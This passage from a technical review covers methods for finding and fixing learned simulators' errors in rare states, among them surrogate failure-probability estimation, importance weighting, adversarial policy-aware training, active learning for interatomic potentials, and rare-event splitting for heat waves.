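
About 70% of the improvement in motion error came from further training without the adversarial agent. Training on the data the agent found reduced motion error by another 4% on all clips and 7% on the hardest tenth. It reduced frame error by 2.5% on all clips but only 1.6% on the hardest tenth, so the claim that the advantage grows on harder clips holds only for motion error. The gain over the second copy was larger, at 4.5% for frame error and 9.1% for motion error, on 27 combinations of actions that occurred in neither the human recordings nor the second copy's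 extra training data.

The results are encouraging, but these differences are small for an experiment with a single training run per setting, and repeated runs might change them. Güzel and colleagues also report results with one setting of the penalty and reward on some tests and another on the rest, using each where they expected it to do well.

The choice of error measure affects which failures a search can find, because a predicted frame can look realistic and still show the result of the wrong action. In one clip, the player moved forward and sideways while turning the camera. The original and improved simulators scored almost the same on three measures of appearance, but the original's motion error was two to three times as large.

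An adversarial search can show that errors exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary use. The agent changes during the search, and the developers keep its worst clips, so the share of failures among those clips does not directly estimate the ordinary failure rate. In principle, a tester could weight each clip by the probability of its actions under the human-like policy divided by their probability under the agent. But the ratios for each action multiply, so a ratio of 1.2 per action becomes about 80 after 24 actions. A search that finds no errors does not justify the 3/n bound either, because its attempts are not independent samples from ordinary use. A better approach is to use the search to find a region and then sample that region separately to measure the error.

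### Estimating a failure probability with a surrogate

Engineers often use a surrogate to estimate how likely a system is to fail. Let u be the uncertain inputs, such as the properties of a material, and let g(u) be the safety margin, for example the highest permitted temperature minus the actual one. The system fails when g(u) ≤ 0. Owen shows that estimating a failure probability ε to within about 10% takes roughly 100/ε runs with ordinary sampling. If one system in 10,000 fails, that is a million runs, which is far too many for most reference systems but not for a surrogate.

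Only the sign of the predicted margin matters for this purpose. If the limit is 100 degrees and the true temperature is 80, a prediction of 60 does no harm. If the true temperature is 101, a prediction of 99 counts a failure as safe. Writing ĝ for the surrogate's prediction, a wrong classification is possible only where

|g(u)| ≤ |g(u) − ĝ(u)|

so errors matter most near the boundary between safe and failed states, where g is close to zero. Even a small error there can have a large effect. Suppose a quantity has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the system fails when it exceeds 4. If the surrogate's predictions near the boundary are too low by 0.1, the estimated failure probability is about 35% too small.

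*Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2026) describes a method that concentrates its reference runs near this boundary. In the larger problems, it starts with 512 reference runs at ordinary random inputs, trains a neural network on them, and uses the network's predictions to shift the sampling distribution toward failure. In each round, it draws 10,000 candidates from the current distribution and selects 70 to run on the reference system. It favours candidates with a predicted margin near zero, but also ones that differ from each other and from earlier training examples. It then retrains the network on the results and uses it to shift the distribution again. Once the distribution is close enough to the predicted failures, the method estimates the failure probability by importance sampling, using the network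 to predict which samples fail.

They tested the method on an artificial problem with two inputs and on three physical problems with 100 inputs. As a control, they ran a version that chose its new reference runs at random from the same kind of candidates. The table gives estimates averaged over 50 repeats, in failures per million.

| Problem | Best available estimate | Selection near the boundary | Random selection |
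|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, four failure regions | 1.21 | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| Diffusion through a random material | 139 | 135 | 109 |
| Heating by a random source | 59.3 | 58.6 | 22 |
| Heat conduction through a random material | 76.3 | 75.7 | 43.9 |

Choosing reference runs near the boundary gave average estimates within 3% of the best available value in every problem, whereas random selection gave estimates 22 to 63% too low. Individual estimates varied more, with standard deviations of 4 to 11% of the average. Random selection used about as many reference runs, or slightly more, so the difference comes from where the runs were placed.

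For the problems with 100 inputs, a single estimate with Gao and Karniadakis's method takes about 720 reference runs, made up of 512 initial runs and about 210 selected later. That is nearly a sixfold reduction from the 4,100 or 4,200 runs needed by adaptive importance sampling that uses the reference system throughout. Gao and Karniadakis report about 220 runs, a 19-fold reduction, because they reused the same 512 initial runs for all 50 repeats and counted only a fiftieth of them towards each. Every repeat therefore began from the same initial surrogate, so the reported spread omits the variation that a different initial sample would cause.

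On the diffusion problem, they also tried AK-MCS, an older method that stops when its surrogate's predictions of which samples fail seem certain enough. It stopped after its initial 220 runs and estimated the failure probability as zero. At the true rate, 220 random runs would include a failure only about 3% of the time. If 220 random runs include no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the failure probability, about a hundred times the true value.

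Gao and Karniadakis prove that the error of their final estimate is at most the sum of two terms, one from states that the surrogate misclassifies and one from the limited number of samples. Drawing more samples reduces only the second. The proof applies to a fixed sampling distribution and does not guarantee that the method will find every way the system can fail. In their experiments, they matched the number of components in the sampling distribution to the number of main failure regions, which an engineer may not know for a new system.

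An engineer can guard against wrong classifications by using the surrogate only to choose the sampling distribution and checking the final samples with the reference system. The surrogate's errors may make the estimate less precise, but they do not bias it as long as the distribution covers every way of failing. If that takes too many reference runs, the engineer can check a random subset and correct the surrogate's estimate using the weighted misclassifications found there.

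## Giving rare states more weight in training

Once tests have located a region where a simulator is inaccurate, the least resource-intensive fix is to retrain it on the same data and give errors in that region more weight. This requires no new runs of the reference system.

### Weighted losses and oversampling

A weighted loss multiplies each example's squared error by a weight wᵢ that the developer chooses:

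L_w = Σᵢ wᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ

Developers use weights in training to make rare states count for more in the average loss than their frequency in actual use would. This differs from testing, where importance weights undo the oversampling of rare states so that the average error reflects actual use.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 training examples come from the rare region. The developer gives each of them a weight of 100 and every other example a weight of 1. The rare examples then have 1,000 of the 10,990 units of weight. If errors are equally large everywhere, the rare examples' share of the loss rises from 0.1% to about 9%.

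Oversampling has the same average effect as weighting the loss, but the noise in the updates differs. The training program draws example i with probability wᵢ/Σⱼwⱼ and uses the ordinary loss, so the expected gradient equals that of L_w. With a weighted loss and batches of 16, only about one batch in 63 contains a rare example, which counts a hundred times as much as each common example. With oversampling, 78% of batches contain at least one rare example. If the rare examples have similar gradients, their contribution to an update varies about ten times as much with weighting as with oversampling. This difference in noise disappears if every update uses the whole training set.

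Both methods still use the same ten examples, so neither reduces the effect of noise in them or adds data for the states between them.

### When weights change the fitted model

Weights matter most when a model cannot fit all the data. In Yin and Li's straight-line example, the true rate of change is −α|x|. If only one training state in a thousand is positive, the best-fitting line is close to αx. Giving the positive states 999 times the weight of the others produces the flat line −α/2. Raising the weight to about 100,000 produces a line with slope −0.88α, close to −αx, which is exact for positive states. Each improvement for positive states makes the fit worse for negative states.

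A network that can fit every example doesn't have this conflict, because its squared loss can reach zero with any positive weights on the examples. Many functions may fit all the examples, but the weights need not affect which one training finds. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, for instance, each gradient descent update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the parameters start at zero, they always remain such a combination. If, in addition, no training input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one combination fits all the examples, so gradient descent ends at the same model with any positive weights.

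The weights still affect how quickly the model fits each example. In the simplest case, a single number determines the prediction for one example, and the error remaining after training time t is proportional to exp(−wt), where w is the example's weight. At t = 0.05, 95% of the error remains for an example with weight 1, but less than 1% remains for one with weight 100. By t = 5, less than 1% remains for both. If a developer stops training early, the resulting model therefore depends on how the examples were weighted.

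Regularisation, a penalty on large internal numbers, can make the difference permanent. If the loss is

w(θ − y)² + λθ²

the best value is θ = wy/(w + λ). With a penalty of λ = 1, a weight of 1 gives half the correct prediction y, and a weight of 100 gives 99% of it. With λ = 0.01, the two weights give 99% and 99.99%. So the effect of the weights depends on a second setting that developers usually choose for other reasons.

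### Weights that fade during training

The main evidence on large networks comes from classifiers. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, varying the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. To compare weightings, they trained nine runs with each and took the majority vote as its label for a test image. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on an image's label. Among single runs that differed only in the random seed, 78% agreed.

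Their explanation starts from the loss that classifiers use. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the score for the correct class exceeds the score for the other. For a correctly classified example with a large margin, the loss is about exp(−m), which never quite reaches zero, so training can go on increasing the margins indefinitely. Multiplying the loss by w gives

w exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w))

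Giving an example a weight of 100 has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln 100, or about 4.6. That matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. Earlier work had proved that a linear classifier's boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, regardless of the weights.

Penalising large parameters in the network keeps the margins from growing without limit, and it preserved some of the effect of the example weights in the experiments. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton could not explain why. Dropout, another common form of regularisation, which switches off random units during training, did not preserve it.

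The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. A language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four passes through the data needed more than 100 before the weights stopped affecting its predictions. With the usual amount of training, the weights may therefore still affect the final model.

Byrd and Lipton found that discarding examples had a lasting effect. When they removed some examples of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other, and giving the remaining examples more weight did not restore the balance. Unlike repeating or weighting examples, removing them changes which points constrain the boundary between the classes.

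Later work mostly supports this account. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained formally why the effect of the weights fades, using margins and the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that, after a finite number of training steps, weights can still matter by affecting the margin and by balancing the training distribution against the intended one. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the argument to weights that change during training. ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, which is ordinary training on the average loss. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reached the same conclusion as Byrd and Lipton.

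None of these experiments tested a simulator that predicts continuous quantities. The linear argument above suggests that example weights would also stop mattering for such a simulator if it fitted every training example exactly, but many simulators never fit that closely. A weather model, for example, cannot match every recorded outcome if similar states led to different weather, so the example weights should still affect its fit.

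There is little direct evidence about weighting rare states in regression. Wade and Teferra describe a 2023 study in which Rudy and Sapsis gave more weight to rare outputs of chaotic systems. This reduced errors at the extremes compared with training on ordinary squared error, but significant errors remained across the full range of states.

### Four ways to choose the weights

The most direct method is to estimate how often each outcome, such as each peak temperature, occurs in the training data and give examples with rarer outcomes more weight. A developer can do this without knowing where the simulator is wrong, but the extra weight also goes to rare outcomes that the simulator already predicts well.

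Weighting by current error avoids that waste, because the weights change as training proceeds. But it gives errors caused by noise that no model could predict the same weight as equally large errors that the simulator could correct. Readings from a faulty rain gauge would get a high weight for as long as they disagreed with the forecasts.

Worst-group training works with regions instead of single examples. The developer defines the regions in advance, and training minimises the largest of their average losses:

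minimise maxₖ Lₖ

One way to do this is to multiply each region's weight by exp(ηLₖ) after every update, where η is a small positive number, and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Regions with large losses gain weight until their losses fall. If only one state in a thousand is positive in the straight-line example, ordinary training leaves a mean squared error of about 1.3α² on the positive states. Worst-group training with positive and negative states as the two groups gives the flat line, which has an error of α²/12 on each group and so reduces the worst group's error by a factor of about 16.

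This method can work poorly when a region is noisy. The region's loss may stay the largest however well the simulator learns it, and it would then take weight from regions where training could still help. The method also has trouble when the simulator fits every training example exactly, because all the training losses are then zero, even in regions where the simulator does badly on new states.

The flat line has the smallest worst-case error, but the path it predicts still falls below zero, so minimizing that error does not always give users what they need.

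Yin and Li choose weights to suit the later calculation. They first train a model in the ordinary way, run the calculation with it, and record every state at which the calculation calls the model. They then retrain with more weight on examples near those states, especially where the model's error is large or the recorded states are few. The new model leads the calculation to somewhat different states, so they repeat the process and stop early. In the straight-line example, putting all the weight on positive states would give the line −αx and the exact path.

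They tested the method on predicting paths, on a control problem and on finding a minimum-energy path, the route between two energy minima that passes over the lowest barrier. To find this route, the method gives more weight to examples near the current estimate, including those near its transition state, and less to the many examples elsewhere on the energy landscape. They report that it was effective on all three, though they call these illustrative examples.

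A developer can find the states that the calculation visits without running the reference system, but has no reference values for those states. The method therefore estimates the errors there from nearby training examples. For this reason, Yin and Li assume that the training data are free of noise and cover every state that the calculation visits, whether it uses the true function or any model that arises during training. Training data from near only one energy minimum do not meet this condition, because they include no examples near the barrier that could be given more weight.

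They also point out that ordinary training would in principle be enough if the model family contained the true function and the data covered all states. The method mainly compensates for limited model capacity.

### Weighting hot plates

Wade and Teferra tested weights on their surrogate for the temperature of a heated plate and got opposite results in two settings. They used the network trained to satisfy the heat equation. For each training case i, they rescaled the current loss to a value ℓ̂ᵢ between 0 and 1 and estimated the density P of these values. The weight was

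Wᵢ = max(0.05, 1 − 0.4 P(ℓ̂ᵢ))

Training gave more weight to cases with an uncommon loss. Most losses were small, so the extra weight went mainly to cases with large errors, which also tended to have the hottest plates. No case could have more than 20 times the weight of another.

In the first setting, they trained on 200 cases and checked the heat equation at about 2,600 points on each plate. In the second, they used only 316 points per plate and a heat source that varied more across the plate. The table gives the largest error, in kelvin, at any point in any case.

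| Setting | Training, unweighted | Training, weighted | Test, unweighted | Test, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,600 points | 16.11 | 7.00 | 76.63 | 96.72 |
| 316 points, more variable source | about 40 | below 10 | 89.99 | 63.96 |

In the first setting, the unweighted network already fitted the training cases fairly well. Its largest test errors came from plates hotter than any in the training data, and reweighting the existing cases could not add information about hotter plates. Wade and Teferra suspect that weighting made the network overfit. The same thing happened with 400 training cases, where weighting lowered the largest training error from 17.9 to 12.7 kelvin but raised the largest test error from 29.7 to 56.7 kelvin.

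In the second setting, the unweighted network had not learned its training cases, and weighting helped it learn them. The largest test error fell by 26 kelvin and the largest training error by about 30 kelvin or more, so the gap did not shrink. The improvement is therefore consistent with a better fit to the training cases and is not evidence that the network extrapolates better.

Wade and Teferra changed the grid and the heat source together, so their comparison cannot show which change made weighting useful. Each figure also comes from one representative training run and depends on a single worst case. They tried three other weighting schemes, none of which did better, and concluded that the best scheme probably depends on the data. A developer can start by checking the training error on the rare examples. Weights may help if that error is large, but they are more likely to cause overfitting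 if it is already small.

In regression, weights can still matter after very long training. These weighted and unweighted networks still differed clearly after 75,000 passes through the data, unlike Byrd and Lipton's classifiers. But the weights kept changing with the errors, and neither network had fitted its training cases exactly.

### Letting an adversarial policy decide where errors count

When a developer will train policies inside a simulator, the states that matter depend on policies that do not exist yet. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat this as a game between the simulator and an adversarial policy. With J(π) and Ĵ(π) again as a policy's expected total reward in the real system and in the simulator, the aim is to find the simulator that minimises

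max over π of |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|

Solving this directly would mean comparing every policy in both systems. They use an upper bound instead:

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γK Σ d(s, a)W(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s in the real system, and γ is the discount factor. W(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation distance, W is small when a predicted joint angle is wrong by a thousandth of a degree. K limits how fast the policy's expected total in the simulator can change between nearby states.

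The bound weights each one-step error by how often a policy encounters it, so errors that some policy can encounter repeatedly matter most. Dann and colleagues therefore train the adversary in the real system with W as its reward. A separate network, the critic, estimates W by learning to distinguish real next states from predicted ones. The simulator learns from the transitions the adversary finds, and the adversary then searches for new errors. Güzel and colleagues used a similar reward for their agent that searched for errors in Minecraft.

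The theorem linking the two problems gives only an upper bound, although they call the link a duality. No policy's scores in the two systems can differ by more than γK times the largest total error that any policy can collect. A policy may collect large errors that cancel out or don't affect its reward, so the adversary won't necessarily find the policy whose score is most wrong in the simulator.

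A second guarantee averages W over the training data instead of over the policy's visits. If no policy in the chosen set visits any state-action pair more than κ times as often as the pair occurs in the data, the difference in scores is at most γKκ times this average. But κ can be very large. For example, if the discounted visits add up to 10 and a policy makes half of them in a region that has probability 0.001 in the data, κ is at least 5,000. If a policy visits a state that never occurs in the data, no finite κ exists and the guarantee doesn't apply.

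The bounds also need K to be finite. Dann and colleagues prove that it is for systems where, roughly, a small difference between states, multiplied by γ, shrinks at each step. If the simulator enlarges differences by 5% a step and γ is 0.99, their condition fails. They also prove that the game converges if both sides learn by methods whose average regret (the loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight) goes to zero. That proof treats the simulator as a freely adjustable probability distribution, and ordinary neural-network training does not guarantee that average regret goes to zero.

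They first compared prediction errors on five control tasks. The initial data under-represented sensitive states, such as those where a foot touches the ground or a joint reaches its limit. The table gives root-mean-square errors, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Ordinary, all states | Adversarial, all states | Ordinary, sensitive states | Adversarial, sensitive states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
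| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

The adversarial method reduced the error on sensitive states by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. But it could collect new transitions in those states, while the ordinary simulator had only the initial data, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the adversarial game and how much from the extra examples.

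A further test on Hopper comes closer to isolating the effect of the weights. When the weights on new examples were capped at 3, the error on sensitive states was 0.077. When they could go up to 10, the error was 0.119 and varied more between runs.

In another experiment, both methods had a million steps in the real environment, which was itself a physics simulation. The ordinary method collected its data with a policy that sought reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each finished simulator. The new policies came close to the best possible score in all four tasks with the adversarial method, but failed in three with the ordinary method.

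This comparison is fairer because both methods had the same amount of data, but it is mainly evidence for letting the adversary choose the data. In the practical version of their method, Dann and colleagues train a second simulator on the collected data with an ordinary likelihood loss and use it as the final simulator. They did not test whether reweighting a fixed data set would give a similar benefit.

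The practical version also adds the task's own reward to the adversary's, to keep the adversary from visiting irrelevant states, such as the tumbling of a robot that has already fallen. Developers have to balance the two rewards carefully. Singh's walking policies failed largely because their simulators had no examples of falls, and an adversary that gives the task reward too much weight would avoid falling as well.

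### Costs for common states and predicted frequencies

Extra weight on rare states leaves less for common ones. In the pendulum task, the error on sensitive states fell by more than half, but the average error rose by 38%. Dann and colleagues attribute this to the simulator using more of its capacity for the sensitive states. Weighting also uses the data less efficiently. In the example with ten rare states weighted a hundredfold, the effective sample size of the training set falls from 10,000 to about 1,100.

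Whether weights also distort the predictions depends on what they are based on. For a given state x, the prediction that minimises the weighted squared error is

c = E[wY | x] / E[w | x]

If w depends only on the state, it cancels out and leaves the ordinary average outcome, E[Y | x]. A flexible model with plenty of data would then make the same predictions with or without the weights. A weight that depends on the outcome shifts the best prediction. In the earlier storm example, giving the 40 metre-per-second wind ten times the weight raises the best prediction from 16 to about 31 metres per second in all five cells. That forecast would miss fewer storms but cause many false alarms.

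The same thing happens to probabilities. If an event has a true probability p and the developer multiplies the weight of its occurrences by w, the best prediction becomes

p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With a weight of w = 100, an event with a true probability p of 1% gets a predicted probability p′ of about 50%. For much rarer events, p′ is close to wp, so a simulator that draws its next state from these probabilities would produce such events almost 100 times as often as it should.

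A developer can solve the formula for p and correct the predictions afterwards, but this assumes that the weights had their full effect. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the effect faded as training went on. A network in which it had faded would need little or no correction, and applying the full correction would make the event look far too rare. The developer can estimate the correction needed by comparing predicted and actual frequencies on held-out data in which rare events occur at their natural rate. With only ten such events, though, this estimate is imprecise.

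## Generating new training data for rare states

Giving ten rare examples more weight doesn't add new ones. To get more, a developer usually has to run the reference system again and choose which states to run it in. If the states were picked at random, few would be rare, so most of the runs would be wasted.

### The active-learning loop

Active learning uses the simulator to find states worth labelling, as Kang and colleagues did for copper iodide. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* describes a loop in which chemists simulate with the current potential, use DFT to label the arrangements on which several models (typically three to eight) disagree strongly, and retrain the models on the old and new data. They repeat this until the disagreement stays below a chosen limit throughout the simulations they care about.

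Some programs check the uncertainty while the simulation is running. *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events* (Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues, 2019) presented one called FLARE. Its model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each predicted force a standard deviation, which grows as an atom's surroundings become less like those in the training data. When the standard deviation exceeds a set multiple of the model's ordinary noise level, FLARE pauses the simulation for a DFT calculation, adds the atoms with the most uncertain forces to the training data and refits the model. About 100 DFT calculations were enough for a range of materials. Silver iodide needed 39, according to the review, and the resulting potential reproduced the sharp rise in the mobility of silver ions between 400 and 450 kelvin.

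The loop can only label states that the exploring simulation reaches, and an ordinary simulation may never reach a rare one. The method that produced 90 hydrogen hops in acetylacetone therefore artificially lowers the energy of atomic arrangements on which the models disagree, so that the simulation drifts toward them.

Several rounds can also work where a single round fails, because each simulation uses the improved potential from the round before. In the review's example, molybdenum disulfide, a gap left by a missing sulfur atom can jump from site to site. Three rounds with 600 DFT calculations recovered the energy along the jump, but a single round of 600 did not, whether the arrangements came from a DFT simulation or from an older learned potential.

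### When the models agree and are wrong

Like a penalty on disagreement, this loop cannot detect an error that all the models share. Where the models share an error, they agree, so the loop never labels the state and the error can survive any number of rounds. Disagreement falls elsewhere, so the loop meets its stopping rule and appears to have finished.

The review reports that disagreement tracked the true error only weakly and unreliably in several recent comparisons. Singh's robot simulator had a similar fault, with a spread far smaller than its errors. In one liquid electrolyte, two designs of potential wrongly made lithium ions pair up. The initial training had seemed sufficient for both, but correcting this error took several more rounds.

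A Gaussian process can also understate its error far from the data, for a different reason. Its variance at x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(x)

Here k(x, x) is the variance before the model has seen any data, K holds the similarities between training examples, k(x) holds their similarities to x, and σₙ is the noise level. The subtracted term is never negative, so σ² cannot exceed k(x, x). Vandermause and colleagues trained a model on aluminium whose atoms they had shifted by up to 5% of the lattice spacing, and tested it on shifts of up to 50%. The average size of the true forces rose from 0.50 to 28.6 electronvolts per ångström. Beyond shifts of 20% the uncertainty had almost reached its ceiling, so it substantially understated the error and was nearly the same for bad predictions as for far worse ones. Understating the error in this way does less harm to the loop than false agreement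 does, because the uncertainty was still well above the noise level and would have triggered a DFT calculation.

Developers can measure how unfamiliar a state is instead of relying on agreement. For potentials that are linear in their adjustable numbers, Podryabinkin and Shapeev introduced an extrapolation grade γ, the largest factor by which a new arrangement could increase the determinant of the matrix of training features. A γ above 1 counts as extrapolation. For example, with a single feature whose largest training value is 2, a new value of 3 gives γ = 1.5. In their test on lithium at its melting point, described in the review, selecting arrangements by γ took about 50 extra DFT calculations, and the simulation never failed. Adding one arrangement every 100 steps took 1,500, and simulations still failed after about 150 picoseconds.

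In a separate test, raising the threshold for γ from 1 to 11 cut the number of DFT calculations from 3,712 to 397 and left the typical force error almost unchanged, but the largest error rose.

Unfamiliar states are not always useful for training, and the review mentions at least one case in which random selection trained a better potential than active learning. A developer can also label some states picked at random from the exploring simulations, regardless of how much the models disagree about them. If 300 independent states chosen this way show no serious error, the 3/n rule puts the share of serious errors among the states those simulations visit below about 1%. Neither random selection nor active learning finds errors in states that the simulations never enter.

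### Variety and ordinary structures

Wang, Rao and Zhu sought variety for its own sake in work on carbon, silicon and table salt, which the review summarises. They pushed each simulation toward arrangements with high entropy, here a measure of how varied the structures are. A filter then kept only the arrangements that widened the range of the data already collected. Models trained on this data had an average energy error 3 to 10 times lower than models trained on the same number of arrangements from random molecular dynamics.

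For carbon, however, this method collected too many distorted structures, so Wang and colleagues built the training set from 80% high-entropy arrangements and 20% near-equilibrium ones from random simulations. According to the review, this mix balanced the accuracy of forces and stresses against the amount of computation needed.

The 20% share of near-equilibrium structures works much like Hesterberg's defensive mixture. Each kind of near-equilibrium structure appears at least a fifth as often as it would in a training set of only such structures, whatever the high-entropy part contains. The best share probably depends on the material, since only carbon needed the blend.

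### Copying promising runs

Active learning finds rare states but not their probabilities. Someone who wants to know how often a heat wave will occur needs both, and rare-event sampling by splitting can provide them. The user starts many runs of the reference system and pauses them at intervals to copy the runs that seem to be heading for the event and stop some of the others.

Suppose a heat wave develops in three stages, and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage passes it. The heat wave's probability is one in a thousand, so 100 ordinary runs would produce 0.1 heat waves on average. With splitting, about 10 of the 100 runs pass the first stage. The user stops the other 90 and replaces each survivor with ten copies, each with a tenth of the original weight. About 10 of these 100 copies pass the second stage, and the user splits them again into 100 copies, each with a weight of 0.01.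 About 10 of those pass the third stage. The estimated probability is 10 × 0.01/100 = 0.001, which matches the true probability. The user gets about ten heat waves to study from roughly the computation needed for 100 ordinary runs.

The weights keep the estimate right on average. If a run of weight w becomes m copies on average, each with weight w/m, the expected total is still w. When m is below 1, the run may stop, and its weight increases if it survives. A run with a one-in-two chance of surviving, for example, has its weight doubled if it does. The estimate stays unbiased under any rule for choosing which runs to copy, provided that every run that could still lead to the event has some chance of surviving, although a poor rule makes the estimate noisier.

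Splitting has two complications. Copies of a deterministic model would all follow the same path, so the user disturbs each one slightly, and chaos then separates them. Copies with a recent common ancestor also remain similar, so ten heat waves from one early survivor contain less information than ten independent ones.

### An emulator as the guide

A region can be cool ten days before a heat wave, so its current temperature is a poor guide to which weather runs are likely to produce one. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* introduces AI+RES, a method that uses a learned simulator's forecasts instead. The simulator was trained on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model. The experiments then started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July from almost the same state and looked for extreme average temperatures in France and the US Midwest over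 the week beginning 1 August.

The runs drifted apart for 20 days. Ten days before the target week, five days before it, and at its start, the emulator made 100 forecasts from each run's current state. A run's score θ was the average of its forecasts, measured in standard deviations above or below the average for all runs. After the final selection, a run's share of the sample was exp(2θ) times its share in ordinary sampling, apart from a constant common to all runs. Relative to an average run, a run one standard deviation above average was therefore represented about 7.4 times as heavily as in ordinary sampling, and each of its copies counted about 1/7.4 as much.

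PlaSim needs so little compute that the developers could run it 50,000 times without splitting and use the results as a reference. In ten repeats, AI+RES gave accurate return periods up to 50,000 years, the limit of that reference. A return period is the average number of years between events of at least a given size. Estimates from 400 ordinary runs were accurate only up to about 50 years. Estimates from splitting guided by the current temperature levelled off beyond return periods of about 100 years, wrongly implying that heat waves could not get any hotter.

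The developers also sampled 50,000 summers from the emulator alone. It produced heat waves much hotter than any in its training data, but the average temperature and its variability were wrong, and the return periods were biased even for events expected once a decade. The emulator still worked well for guiding the splitting, because its forecasts only had to rank the runs, while PlaSim produced the temperatures and the weights corrected the frequencies.

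For events with a 10,000-year return period, AI+RES produced over 100 times as many examples as the same number of ordinary runs. In the Midwest, ordinary sampling would also have needed over 100 times as many runs to estimate the probability as precisely as AI+RES did. In France, it would have needed at most 25 times as many, and this fell to 10 times for the rarest events. The developers attribute the fall mainly to chance in the ten repeats. They suspect that the emulator forecasts France less well because its inputs omit soil moisture.

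These figures leave out the computing time for the forecasts. Each PlaSim run lasted 37 days, but guiding it took 3,600 days of emulated weather. The emulator was only about ten times as fast as PlaSim on the machines used, so the forecasts took roughly ten times as long as the runs they guided. An emulator can be 10,000 times as fast as a detailed weather model, and the forecasts would then take about 1% as long as the runs. The emulator was also trained on 100 years of data, more than twice the 41 years simulated in the 400 runs, though one emulator can be used for many experiments.

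The return periods describe one summer simulated repeatedly from the same starting state, in a model with a fixed climate. For France, the developers used the start of the summer that had the hottest target week in the training data. A 10,000-year heat wave by this measure could be more common or rarer in PlaSim's climate as a whole, which also differs from the Earth's.

AI+RES's developers propose using catalogues of such events to train and validate emulators, but they did not test this. Training only on the runs that survive selection could bias an emulator. Suppose half the runs passing through some state then get hotter and half get cooler, and the next selection keeps five hotter runs for every cooler one. An emulator trained only on the surviving runs would learn that runs get hotter after this state five times in six. The bias disappears if the training data include every stretch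 of simulation up to the next selection, including the runs that stopped there, because each stretch follows PlaSim's own dynamics. It would also disappear if the emulator's inputs fully determined what happens next, but this emulator's inputs do not include soil moisture.

### Storms from a generative model

Some places have only a short rainfall record and no trusted simulator that is practical to run often enough. StormGen, the rainfall generator in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, produces new storms from the record itself. The record covers southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024 and contains 389 separate storms, 268 of which were used for training. Given the first six hours of a real storm and a requested duration and severity, StormGen generates the remaining hours all at once.

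To test whether this fills gaps, StormGen's developers took the 2% of reference storms with the rarest combinations of duration and peak intensity and checked how many had a close counterpart in each of several catalogues of 6,000 entries. StormGen's catalogue had one for 45% of these storms, compared with 33% for a catalogue of storms from the record and 3% for one made by transposition, an older method that moves recorded storms to new places on the map. The uncertainty ranges for 45% and 33% overlap, so the developers claim only that StormGen matches a real catalogue of the same size. Even the real catalogue is less varied than its size suggests, because the record covers ten years and has only 389 storms, too few to supply 6,000 independent entries.

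The generated storms also tend to last too long and bring too much rain. In the Hurricane Harvey test, StormGen's median rainfall over two Houston watersheds was 268 millimetres in 24 hours, against 168 in the reference data. The developers therefore advise calibrating the storms before using them to estimate how often a given amount of rain will fall.

According to the paper's introduction, adding generated storms to 12 historical ones raised the share of later flood responses with a close match from 60% to 76%. According to the results section, the share rose from 72.4% to 96.6%, and the added storms were altered copies of historical ones, used in place of StormGen's output, so neither pair of figures measures what StormGen adds.

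A generative model cannot add information about how often rare storms occur, because everything it produces comes from its training record, its inputs, its design and random numbers. If 4 of the 389 recorded storms exceed some threshold, they determine the frequency only to within about 50%. A perfect imitation of the record with 6,000 storms would contain about 62 above the threshold, which would seem to determine the frequency to within 13%. The real uncertainty would still be about 50%, because the 6,000 storms, equivalent to 154 years at the recorded rate of 39 a year, contain only ten years' worth of evidence.

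A generator can add combinations of duration, intensity and movement that the record lacks, if it has correctly learned how they go together. The test on withheld storms is some evidence that StormGen has learned this. Its generated storms are useful for checking whether a drainage system could cope with rain that arrives in an unfamiliar order. They are riskier as training data for another simulator, because that simulator would learn StormGen's excess rain as if it were real. Splitting has less of this problem because each new run uses the reference system's equations.

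### Collecting data where the policy goes

When a simulator's purpose is to train a policy, the developer can collect new data from the states that the policy reaches in the real environment. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tried this on a computer game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. The simulator first learned from about 2,000 games by existing players, scripted opponents and random play. Kieto then trained a policy entirely inside the simulator and repeatedly ran the newest version in the real game. A quarter of every batch of the simulator's training data came from the 100 most recent of these games.

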